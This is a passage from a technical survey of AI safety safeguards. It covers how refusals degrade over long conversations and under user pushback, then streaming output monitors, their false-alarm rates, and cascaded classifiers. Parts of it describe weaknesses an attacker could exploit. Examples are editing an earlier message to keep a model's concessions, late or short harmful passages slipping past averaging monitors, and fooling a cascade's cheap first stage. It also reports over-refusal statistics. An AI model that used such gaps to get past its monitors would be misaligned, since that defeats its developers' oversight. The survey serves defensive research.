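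These changes don't all go in the same direction, and some may have little to do with safety. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero, so these models were also losing the ability to do the work. The paper suggests that something other than safety training may trigger some of the additional refusals. Random text is also a poor substitute for a conversation, and because the padding came in a single prompt, the models had no earlier replies of their own to be consistent with.

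There is the least evidence about the most ordinary case, in which someone chats harmlessly for an hour and then makes one dangerous request. No published experiment seems to place the same harmful request after one, ten and fifty ordinary exchanges. Without such an experiment, we can't separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effects of the user's persistence and the model's earlier concessions.

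### When the user pushes back

Safe behaviour sometimes means holding a position that the user rejects. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested whether models would keep abstaining from certain medical questions while a user suggested one wrong answer after another. Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B abstained 60–70% of the time when they saw all the options at once. On complex real-world cases, they kept abstaining through every suggestion less often than would be expected by chance. These larger models defended correct answers much better than they defended abstentions. Declining a harmful request is a different task, but it also requires a model to keep withholding an answer under pressure.

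*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in 150 conversations each. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then kept declining recommendations of outside help until the chatbot stopped making them. Companies' flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent. The least persistent included all four Claude models and models from the DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families.

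Common Sense Media (2026), which used accounts representing teenagers, reached a more favourable conclusion about Claude, finding that it offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. Part of the difference may come from the product around the model. According to Anthropic's account of its protections for users' wellbeing, a separate classifier on Claude.ai displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk, whatever the model writes.

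*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, users tend to escalate or leave. It recommends acknowledging the user's point of view and offering another way forward. A count of repeated referrals therefore measures persistence, but it is weak evidence of whether the later replies would help anyone.

### What developers report

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) says that ChatGPT's safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards. The statement includes no measurements.

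Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new test set of difficult long conversations. The company estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on this set. It had also begun moving some sensitive conversations to safer models and reminding users to take breaks during long sessions.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that further training improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a rise from 40% to 60% and one from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements. The same update introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry relevant warning signs from one conversation into later ones. A request that looks harmless in a new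 chat may look concerning alongside an earlier statement of intent to cause harm.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card for updated ChatGPT models, reports absolute rates from long conversations with simulated users. In the self-harm test, the share of messages that complied with policy rose from 85.2% for the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 96.7% for the June version, then fell to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of violations tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI saw no corresponding increase in tests with real users, and it built the simulations around difficult cases, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. They also average over all the messages in a conversation, which hides any decline from early turns to late ones.

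Anthropic reports separate scores for single messages and whole conversations about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of clearly risky single messages but in only 56% of multi-turn scenarios. For Opus 4.5, the figures were 98.6% and 86%. The multi-turn test also judges behavior such as whether Claude asks clarifying questions, so the gap isn't due to length alone. Still, Opus 4.1's single-message score was a poor guide to how it would do in a conversation. Single-turn and multi-turn performance can also change separately in newer models. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models did, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 over multiple turns.

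Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring the effect of earlier context. A newer model continues real conversations about mental health struggles, some of which older Claude models handled badly, as if the earlier replies were its own. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.5 91%, so a model can evidently respond well even when earlier replies were bad.

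That ability doesn't extend to every kind of drift. In a similar test on conversations where Claude may have told users what they wanted to hear, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, while Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Anthropic attributes the difference to training choices. It had trained Haiku to push back more and found that this could sometimes feel excessive.

OpenAI tests its models against simulated attackers who adapt and escalate over a conversation. The August versions of GPT-5.6 did about as well in these tests as recent predecessors.

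### Ending the conversation

Some safeguards work only between turns. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end a chat (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). Claude may do so when a user asks it to, or as a last resort after several failed attempts to redirect a harmful or abusive conversation. Anthropic developed the feature mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare, though it also sees some relevance to safeguards. When a reporter for The Decoder tried to trigger the feature, the model kept chatting (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*).

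Once Claude ends a chat, the user can't send more messages in it but can open a new one immediately. Ending the chat works as a safeguard mainly by removing the accumulated context. A persistent user has to start again at the first turn, where the models Salmani and Lewis tested were safest. But the user can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, which keeps everything before that message, including any concessions Claude had already made.

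Anthropic tells Claude not to end a conversation if the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else, because closing the chat could cut off a person in crisis. Safety in those conversations therefore still depends on Claude's later answers and on any outside monitor that reads the whole exchange.

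## Moderating an answer while it is being written

A model's own refusals protect the opening of an answer far better than the rest, so the safety of the later text depends largely on streaming moderation. Many good guard models are already available for this, but most were trained on complete answers and make many more mistakes on unfinished ones.

### Guard models that learned from complete answers

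*From Judgment to Interference* measured how much accuracy such classifiers lose when they judge an answer that is still being written. The researchers fine-tuned several language models to classify complete answers as harmful or harmless, then tested each in two ways. In one test, the classifier judged the complete answer once. In the other, it judged the text after every new token and stopped the answer once it had judged the text harmful a set number of times, between 1 and 10.

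| Classifier | Harmful answers caught, complete text | Harmless answers stopped, complete text | Harmful answers caught, growing text | Harmless answers stopped, growing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 96.0% | 3.1% | 96.5% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 94.5% | 3.2% | 90.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.3% | 1.9% | 98.7% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 6.7% | 98.4% | 36.8% |

The paper's prediction is that these classifiers will stop harmful answers late, because they judge better with more text. The problem in its results was instead that all of the classifiers stopped far more harmless answers, though most still caught nearly all the harmful ones.

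*SentGuard* found the same weakness in guard models that anyone can download. On a test set that includes reasoning traces, Qwen3Guard-Gen, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 all had F1 scores above 91 on complete answers. When they read the same material sentence by sentence, they flagged 45% to 59% of the safe answers at some point. Llama Guard 4 flagged 27%. On four older benchmarks, these guards' rates ranged from 4% to 26%.

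Checking an answer at every token causes more false alarms than checking it once at the end, partly because each check is another chance for error. If a classifier had a 0.2% chance of a false alarm at each token, and its errors were independent, it would stop 45% of harmless 300-token answers (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰). The other likely cause is training only on complete answers. A classifier trained this way may flag a description of a scam before the next sentence explains how to avoid it.

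### What label belongs on half an answer

Training on unfinished answers should help with the second cause, but it requires deciding how to label them. *From Judgment to Interference* describes an answer that first calls poaching illegal and damaging to local communities, then says "However" and gives a step-by-step guide. The answer as a whole is harmful, but its first half is not. If every token inherits the label of the whole answer, the monitor learns to treat condemnation of poaching as a sign of harm. If only the last token has a label, the monitor learns nothing about when to stop the answer.

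People could mark the point where each answer turns harmful, but this is slow and they often disagree. Alibaba's Qwen team had annotators mark the first unsafe sentence instead of the first unsafe token, partly because agreement between annotators was low (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). Even then, the team had to discard the answers on which annotators disagreed.

A label can record either whether the text so far is harmful or whether it is likely to become harmful. Monitors trained on the second kind of label should flag text earlier, and much of the disagreement about early flags comes from the choice between the two.

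### Labelling individual tokens

The Streaming Content Monitor, which *From Judgment to Interference* introduced, learns from a label on every token. To get these labels cheaply, the researchers built a dataset called FineHarm, with about 29,000 pairs of a prompt and an answer:

1. Three existing moderation systems voted on whether an answer was harmful.
2. A language model labelled each sentence, and the researchers discarded answers whose sentence labels contradicted the overall label.
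3. In each harmful sentence, software marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and left words such as "of" unmarked.

The researchers had first tried two subtler ways to label harmful words. One compared how probable each word was under an aligned model and an uncensored version of it, and the other asked a strong language model to pick out the harmful words. They judged that neither gave reasonable labels. Their final method is crude because it marks every noun in a harmful sentence, including nouns that would be harmless elsewhere. But it still distinguishes the harmful parts of an answer from the harmless ones, and it marked only 33% of the words in harmful answers to harmful prompts.

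The monitor takes in the prompt and the answer so far, and gives the probability that the newest token is harmful. During training, a second scorer judges the complete answer, and an extra term in the training objective ties the two together. If c is the probability that the complete answer is harmful and m is the highest score of any token in it, training pushes up

1 − c + c × m.

This quantity is low only when the whole answer looks harmful but no single token does. The extra term therefore trains the token scorer to flag at least one token in every harmful answer. Without this term, the larger monitor's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores on harmful and harmless answers, fell from 97.5 to 96.1. The full version caught 97.2% of harmful answers and stopped 2.3% of harmless ones.

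Those results come from test answers with the same kind of labels as the training data. *PGuard* later tested the monitor on eight benchmarks, where its F1 averaged only 78.2. The monitor scored 97.3 on FineHarm, but 59.0 on XSTest and 64.6 on S-Eval.

The Qwen team's streaming monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, also learns from token labels, but its labels mark a single boundary in each harmful answer. The team located the boundary automatically:

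1. They cut the answer after each token and had several language models write continuations from there.
2. A guard model judged each completed answer. If it found at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the cut became a candidate.
3. A larger language model read only the text before the cut and judged whether that text was already unsafe, with instructions not to guess what came next.
4. The first token to pass both tests became the boundary. Tokens before it counted as safe, and it and all later tokens took the label of the complete answer.

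The third step is needed because language models sometimes continue harmless text in a harmful way, which would put the boundary too early. The finished monitor is a Qwen3 model with two added classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer. It labels each token safe, controversial or unsafe, and flags an answer only after two unsafe or controversial tokens in a row, so that a single isolated label can't stop the answer. On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for a version of the same size that reads complete answers.

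### Learning from one label per answer

Labels for complete answers are much easier to collect. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) used only these labels to train Kelp, a small add-on monitor that reads the protected model's internal states without changing the model.

The simplest way to use such labels is to train the monitor to be right at the last token, but Li and colleagues give two reasons why this works badly. The monitor comes to depend on cues at the end of the answer, so it flags harmful answers late. And because nothing in training controls its earlier scores, a single high one can stop a harmless answer. In one of their experiments, a monitor trained this way had an F1 of 84.3 when only its prediction at the last token counted, but 50.9 when any token could stop the answer.

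One approach is to train the monitor on the assumption that answers begin harmlessly and stay harmful once they turn harmful. The monitor learns to label the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and to give the last ten the label of the complete answer. For the tokens in between, training penalizes scores that fluctuate and harm scores that fall.

Kelp also has a memory, which it updates at each token:

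new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × new evidence

Here z lies between 0 and 1, and the monitor recomputes it each time. Strong evidence can overwrite the memory quickly, while ambiguous tokens change it little. A further step then extrapolates the latest change slightly. With both the memory and the new training method, F1 was 83.3 when any token could stop the answer. With the training method alone, it was only 41.2, so the two depend on each other. *PGuard* also found that memory helps. On one of its two base models, average F1 on answers was 79.5 when the monitor judged each token's internal state separately and 86.0 with a recurrent memory.

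The assumption of a harmless start is false for answers that are harmful from the first word, and training on those answers teaches the monitor to treat harm in the first ten tokens as harmless. Li and colleagues still report a large overall benefit. When they replaced every flagged answer with a refusal, the share of harmful answers fell from 16.5% to 2.0%, while a general helpfulness score fell only from 7.74 to 7.66 out of 10.

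Kelp reads a model's internal states, so it has to be trained for each model it protects. The training data can come from other models, preferably closely related ones. For Qwen3-8B, answers from Qwen3-14B worked nearly as well as Qwen3-8B's own, while answers from a Llama model worked noticeably worse, especially when any single token could stop the answer.

### Using what a guard model already represents

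Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *NExT-Guard* that streaming monitors don't need token-level labels. They reason that a guard model that correctly judges a complete answer must have gathered evidence as it read, so its internal states should already contain a signal for each token.

To extract that signal, they use a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Individual features often correspond to concepts a person would recognize. Fang and colleagues ran a set of safe and unsafe samples through the guard and recorded the highest value each feature reached in each sample. They then scored every feature:

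s = (mean in unsafe samples − mean in safe samples) / (standard deviation in unsafe samples + standard deviation in safe samples)

A feature scores high if it is consistently stronger in unsafe material. NExT-Guard keeps the highest-scoring features, typically 32. At each new token, it multiplies each feature's current value by its score s, adds up the results, and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold. The method needs a trained autoencoder and a label for each complete sample, but nobody has to mark which tokens are harmful.

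Fang and colleagues report that NExT-Guard averaged an F1 of 84.3 on three benchmarks of answers, compared with 77.0 for the best earlier streaming monitor, a version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. That lead comes almost entirely from one benchmark, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 63.7. On the other two, NExT-Guard was 3.4 points behind and 0.2 points ahead.

*PGuard* found the reverse order on SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 80.0 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 93.0. Across all eight benchmarks, NExT-Guard averaged 63.4 and Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged 83.0. These results may understate NExT-Guard's performance, because *PGuard*'s researchers had to choose its settings themselves and ran it on a general-purpose model instead of a guard model. Even so, NExT-Guard's claimed advantage over monitors trained on token labels looks doubtful.

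### Forecasting how the answer will continue

StreamGuard, the monitor in *Predict, Don't React*, estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. For a prompt x and the first t tokens of an answer, written y₁…yₜ, the quantity to predict is

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = the average of harm(x, y₁…yₜ + continuation) over plausible continuations,

where harm is a guard model's score for the finished answer, from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated this average by sampling. They cut training answers at many points, had four language models write four continuations each from every cut, and averaged the guard's scores. If the guard gave 12 of the 16 finished answers a score of 1 and the rest 0, the monitor would learn to predict 0.75 at that point. At the end of an answer, where nothing is left to forecast, it learns the answer's actual label.

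Sampling happens only while the training data are being prepared. When deployed, StreamGuard reads the text and produces its forecast directly, in a few milliseconds. It doesn't need access to the protected model's internal states. The same training data worked for monitors built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

The Qwen team also used sampled continuations to make the labels for Qwen3Guard-Stream, but treated expected harm as a source of error and added a judge to remove it. If an answer has promised dangerous instructions but not yet given any, Qwen3Guard-Stream should learn to call the text safe, while StreamGuard should learn to give it a high harm score.

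The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) was an earlier system for predicting harm from partial answers. According to *Predict, Don't React*, it was trained on partial answers that were each labelled with the verdict on the complete answer. The paper's objection is that this marks even an opening word like "The" as unsafe whenever the complete answer is judged unsafe.

The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a classifier trained on many answers that begin with "The" should learn roughly what share of them end badly, which is also a forecast. Each complete answer acts as one sampled continuation. StreamGuard's sixteen continuations give a less noisy estimate, which should matter most for openings that are rare in the training data. The paper doesn't directly compare StreamGuard with Anthropic's classifiers, because Anthropic hasn't released them.

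StreamGuard missed fewer harmful answers than Qwen3Guard-Stream, at about the same rate of false alarms. On 813 unsafe answers published by the Qwen team, StreamGuard missed 4.9% and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 7.9%. Their F1 scores, 97.5 and 95.9, only restate these miss rates, because false alarms are impossible when every answer is unsafe. On a separate set of harmless answers that share vocabulary with harmful requests, StreamGuard wrongly stopped 4.5% and Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly stopped 4.6%.

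### When each monitor fires

The published results on timing use several different yardsticks.

| Monitor | Answers tested | When it fired |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | Harmful answers from FineHarm | About 50% within the first 10% of tokens, over 80% within the first 30%; 18% of the way through on average |
| *PGuard* | Unsafe answers that it detected | 86.3% within the first 10% of tokens |
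| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 813 unsafe answers without reasoning traces | First flag in the sentence that people had marked in nearly 86.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 569 unsafe outputs with reasoning traces | Within 128 tokens in about 66.8% |
| StreamGuard | The same 813 answers | By the end of the marked sentence in 92.6%, later in 2.5%, never in 4.9% |

The figures for the Streaming Content Monitor and *PGuard* give the position of flags relative to the length of the answer, so they don't show whether a flag came before or after the harm began. Many of the Streaming Content Monitor's flags may well have come before it, because the harmful words in FineHarm are spread fairly evenly through the answers.

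The results on the 813 answers do use human-marked sentences, but according to a footnote in *Predict, Don't React*, the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the answers. A monitor that flagged the first sentence of every answer would therefore land in the marked sentence 91% of the time, more often than Qwen3Guard-Stream did. It would also get a perfect score on StreamGuard's measure, which counts a flag as on time if it comes before the marked sentence ends. The set tests whether a monitor reacts to harmful answers, but barely tests whether it can wait through a long harmless opening.

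Reasoning traces are harder to moderate, which the Qwen team attributes to their informal and loosely structured writing. The 66.8% and the 86.0% measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the size of the decline.

### Early flags and premature flags

Fang and colleagues consider it a mistake for a monitor to flag an answer before the harmful content begins. They sampled 300 answers in which the unsafe parts were easy to locate and had people mark the tokens with explicitly risky content. They then plotted where in the answers each monitor first fired and where the marked content began. NExT-Guard's flags followed roughly the same distribution as the human marks. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor fired near the beginning much more often, which Fang and colleagues attribute to overreacting to keywords.

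A match between the distributions of flag positions and harm onsets is weak evidence that a monitor flags harm at the right time. Suppose harm begins a tenth of the way into one answer and halfway through another. A monitor that flagged the first answer halfway through and the second a tenth of the way in would match the distribution perfectly but be wrong both times. A better analysis would report the distance between flag and onset within each answer.

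The comparison also includes only answers that turned harmful. A forecaster would count an early flag on one of these as a success because it stopped the answer before the user saw anything dangerous, but the same flag would be a false alarm if the answer had been about to turn into a warning. We can't tell whether a flag was justified from its position relative to the onset of harm, because that depends on how the answer would have ended.

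Firing earlier can certainly increase false alarms. *Predict, Don't React* varied how the sixteen scores at each cut were combined into one training target:

| Training target | Flagged by the end of the marked sentence | Unsafe answers missed | Harmless answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of the 16 scores | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest of the 16 scores | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

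A monitor trained on the worst continuation catches unsafe answers sooner and misses fewer of them than one trained on the average, but it stops one and a half times as many harmless answers. Forecasts also depend on which models write the continuations. The trained monitor flagged 93.8% of the unsafe answers by the end of the marked sentence when Llama 3 8B alone wrote them, and 85.9% when Qwen2.5 7B alone did. The protected model may behave differently from both. If it declines where they would comply, for example, a forecast based on their behaviour will be too pessimistic.

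Some independent evidence supports the charge of overreacting to keywords. In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream on four benchmarks of sensitive but harmless material, and it caused refusals in 28.4% of cases. They warn that a streaming monitor may, for example, stop a discussion of overdose prevention at the word "overdose".

The remedy is to check each alarm against a forecast of the rest of the answer. When the monitor flags a token, a second version of the same model predicts in outline how the answer will continue, reasons about the whole, and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are unsafe. Adding the forecasting step cut mistaken refusals by about three-quarters, from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the success rate of attacks barely changed, rising from 12.0% to 12.5%.

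The forecast may not account for all of the improvement, because the second model also reasons at length before it decides. Much of the original problem also came from the monitor's small size, since the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream caused mistaken refusals in only 11.4% of cases without any forecast.

Other results show that a monitor can catch unsafe answers early without flagging many safe ones. On the BeaverTails benchmark, *SentGuard*'s monitor and WildGuard caught similar shares of unsafe answers in the first sentence, 76.3% and 77.9%. But WildGuard flagged 23.8% of the safe answers at some point, while *SentGuard*'s monitor flagged 7.9%.

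Researchers could settle the dispute most directly by taking the answers that a monitor stops before any harmful text appears and having the protected model finish each one several times from that point. The early flags would be good forecasts if 95% of the finished answers were harmful, but mostly premature if only 40% were. To compare monitors fairly, researchers would also need to set them to the same rate of false alarms on ordinary harmless answers, then measure how much harmful text each one let through. No published comparison appears to include all of these steps.

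Even an accurate prediction that an answer will become harmful doesn't always justify stopping it immediately. A monitor that checks every token can wait until the harm begins and still cut the answer off within a few words. That delay matters little if the answer becomes dangerous only over several paragraphs, but it matters a lot if a single line contains all the harm, such as a private person's home address. Waiting is also riskier when checks are further apart, because more of the answer can reach the user before the next check.

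## How often to check: delay, exposure and false alarms

Checking more often limits how much harmful text is released, but it adds false alarms and takes computing time that may slow the answer down. Two monitors that judge any given passage equally well can therefore perform very differently if one checks every token and the other checks every 200 tokens.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags harmless text in a proportion a of its checks, and a single flag stops the answer. If its errors are independent, a harmless answer gets past n checks with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, so the chance of a wrongful stop is

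1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

When n × a is small, this is close to n × a. The middle column of the table gives the result for an error rate of 0.1% per check. The last column gives the error rate per check that would keep wrongful stops to 0.1% of harmless answers.

| Checks per answer | Harmless answers stopped, at 0.1% per check | Error rate per check needed to stop only 0.1% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
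| 16 | 1.6% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Checking a short answer after every sentence might take 16 checks, while checking a 750-word answer after every token might take 1,000. Over 1,000 checks, a monitor that is right about harmless text 99.9% of the time on each check would stop most harmless answers.

In practice, errors are correlated because consecutive checks cover almost the same text. If all the checks on an answer always agreed, the extra ones would add no false alarms and the rate would stay at 0.1%. If 1,000 token checks behaved like 20 independent ones, the rate would be 2.0%. However the errors are related, the rate is between a and n × a.

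Errors also cluster in particular kinds of answers. Suppose that 1% of harmless answers concern toxicology, and that a monitor gives a false alarm on 10% of its checks of those answers and never on others. Its average error rate per check is again 0.1%. With 1,000 checks per answer, it would stop practically every toxicology answer and no others, so it would stop 1% of harmless answers overall instead of 63%. But anyone who works in toxicology would find the assistant useless.

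*SentGuard* shows that repeated checking can matter even for a strong model. GPT-5.5, used as a guard without special training, averaged an F1 of 86.1 on complete answers, close to the best score of 88.7. When it judged the same kinds of material sentence by sentence, it flagged between 7% and 29% of safe answers at least once, depending on the benchmark. The monitor trained for the task flagged 7.4% on average. With 16 independent checks per answer, an error rate of 0.48% per check would produce that rate.

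A monitor can reduce false alarms by acting only after two flags in a row, as Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard do. If false flags were independent and occurred at 0.1% of tokens, this rule would cut the share of harmless 1,000-token answers that are stopped from 63% to about 0.1%. The actual benefit must be smaller, because a phrase that triggers a false flag at one token will often trigger another at the next.

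### Setting the threshold for a whole answer

Developers rarely know how strongly a monitor's errors are correlated across checks, so they can't reliably calculate the false-alarm rate for whole answers from the rate for single checks. Instead, they can measure it by running the monitor on a large set of harmless answers and recording its highest score in each one. They then set the threshold so that only the intended share of those scores exceeds it. This accounts for both the correlation and the number of checks.

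*Constitutional Classifiers++* sets thresholds by whole conversations, at the level where a classifier would stop 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. A target this low requires a lot of data, because only about ten in a sample of 10,000 harmless conversations would exceed the threshold, and chance alone would typically move that count by about three in either direction.

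The false-alarm rate can also change when the traffic changes. Two of the systems in the paper had thresholds set for a rate of 0.1% on WildChat, but in their first week of real use they stopped only 0.073% and 0.038% of traffic. Longer answers would increase the rate, since a token-level monitor has 25 times as many chances to raise a false alarm in a 5,000-token answer as in a 200-token answer. A developer whose product starts writing long reports should therefore measure the rate again on those reports.

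### Combining scores over a long text

A monitor that scores every token also needs a rule for turning those scores into a decision. It could use their mean, their maximum, or a moving average, which gives most weight to recent tokens. One common version updates the average at each token:

new average = α × newest score + (1 − α) × old average

Here α is between 0 and 1, and a higher α makes the average respond faster. The system compares the average's maximum with the threshold.

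The next table uses invented scores to compare the three rules. Harmless tokens normally score 0.05 and harmful ones 0.95, and α is 0.5.

| Text | Mean | Highest single score | Highest moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, 50 of them harmful | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 tokens, 50 of them harmful | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 tokens, 50 of them harmful | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2,000 harmless tokens, one scored 0.95 by mistake | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

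The same harmful passage gives a mean score of 0.50 in the short text but only 0.05 in the longest one, almost the same as for harmless text. The maximum detects the passage at any length, but a single wrongly scored token also triggers it. With a threshold of 0.8, the moving average is not triggered by that token and detects the harmful passage at its third token.

Averaging has a further problem in streaming, where the monitor can average only the tokens written so far. If the harmful passage comes first, the running mean starts at 0.95 and the monitor stops the answer immediately. If it comes after 1,950 harmless tokens, the running mean never rises above 0.07. Like shallow alignment, a monitor built this way would be weak against harm that appears late in an answer.

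Smoothing over more tokens filters out longer runs of errors, but it can hide short harmful passages. If the monitor in the same example averaged the last 16 tokens, 14 of them would have to be harmful for the average to reach 0.8. A ten-token home address would raise the average only to 0.61, so the monitor would miss it.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared two scoring rules for probes that detect prompts seeking information about biological weapons. One rule used the mean over the whole prompt, and the other used the highest moving average, with an α of 0.5. Training was the same for both. The mean did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the main model. The moving average did better than a classifier using about 2% as much, but worse than one using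 9%. They attribute the weakness of the mean to long inputs, in which harmless text drowns out the signal. The experiment covered only prompts, but the arithmetic is the same for answers.

### Training a probe to wait for evidence

*Constitutional Classifiers++* applies smoothing during training as well. Its probe reads the protected model's internal states at every layer and scores each token. During training, the researchers averaged these scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so only consistent evidence of harm produced a high value. In use, they replaced the window with a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

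Each training example had a single label for the whole exchange. With ordinary training, the probe would learn to forecast harm. If half the exchanges that begin with a certain harmless opening turn harmful, it would give that opening a 50% probability of harm. Anthropic's researchers instead wanted the probe's score to stay low until harmful content appeared.

They achieved this by giving each position a different weight in the training error. If z(t) is the smoothed score at position t, its weight is

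w(t) = e^(z(t)/τ) / Σ e^(z(s)/τ),

where the sum runs over all scored positions s, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The researchers set τ to 1. The total error is the sum of w(t) times the error at each position, which is −log of the probability the probe gives to the correct label.

Suppose a hypothetical exchange scores −4, −4 and 4 at three positions, which correspond to probabilities of harm of about 2%, 2% and 98%. The first two positions get weights of 0.03% each, and the last gets 99.93%. If the exchange is harmful, the total error is 0.02, compared with 2.7 if all positions counted equally, so training does almost nothing to raise the two low scores. If the exchange is harmless, the error is 4.0 instead of 1.4, so training strongly lowers the high score. This weighting suits streaming, where one high score is enough to stop an answer.

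The weights always add up to 1, so if the probe scores every position low on a harmful exchange, the error remains. Some positions must still have weight, and training raises their scores.

The researchers tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it most. A smoothing window of around 16 tokens worked best, while no smoothing and very long windows both did worse. Training on the highest score so far also did worse, which the researchers attribute partly to this method correcting only the highest-scoring position.

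With all these features, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. These attacks came from a fixed collection, so the 1.4% doesn't measure how the probe would fare against someone trying to evade it.

### A cheap check on everything, an expensive one on a few

Constant monitoring is practical only if each check takes very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of a model with 46 layers, each representing a token with 4,096 numbers. A probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

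The production system therefore works in two stages, an arrangement known as a cascade. The probe monitors every exchange as the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system ran alongside the live service for Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. More than 99% of the probe's alarms ended without a stop, so most of its mistakes used some computing time but didn't interrupt the user. The probe's threshold can therefore be low enough to catch weak signs of harm.

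Cunningham and colleagues give a simple formula for the cost of such a system:

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage,

where f is the fraction of harmless traffic that reaches the second stage. An earlier cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* used a small language model as its first stage, at about a third of the cost of the second, and escalated about 10% of traffic. If one run of the second stage costs 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Replacing that first stage with a nearly free probe and escalating 5.5% brings the total down to about 0.055. That is roughly an eightfold reduction, which matches the one the paper reports.

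The two stages also tend to make different mistakes. On the collected attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Independent errors are harmful when any one check can stop an answer, because the false alarms add up, but useful when a system averages two scores or requires both checks to agree, because one check can then correct the other. For the same reason, a cascade can sometimes slightly outperform its stronger classifier used alone, as Cunningham and colleagues found.

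They also warn that a cascade may create a new weakness. If an attacker can get the low-compute first stage to classify a harmful request as harmless, the stronger classifier never checks it. Good average performance on a fixed test set can't rule this out.

### Delay and exposure

Delay is the extra time a user waits because of a check. Exposure is the amount of unsafe text the user sees before the system stops the answer. Which of the two a user experiences depends mainly on whether the system releases text before or after checking it.

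Suppose the model writes v tokens per second, the system checks chunks of c tokens, and each check takes g seconds. If the system holds back each chunk until it passes, the first words appear after

c / v + g seconds.

If the system releases text immediately, a user can see up to

c + v × g

unsafe tokens, assuming the check catches the harm at the first opportunity. Take a model writing 80 tokens per second and a check lasting 0.1 seconds. With 200-token chunks, the user either waits 2.6 seconds for the first words or may see up to 208 unsafe tokens. With ten-token chunks, the wait is about 0.2 seconds and the exposure at most 18 tokens, but the system runs 20 times as many checks.

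*SentGuard* estimated the delay from checks between sentences by replaying test answers at different writing speeds. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and one check took 36 milliseconds. If the model paused during every check, the answer would finish 576 milliseconds late (16 × 36).

The paper's own design avoids most of this delay by letting the model write the next chunk into a hidden buffer while the guard checks the previous one. At 160 tokens per second, the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write a ten-token chunk, so each check finishes before the next chunk is ready. Only the final check delays the answer, by 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes a chunk in about 31 milliseconds, so the guard falls slightly behind on each one and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

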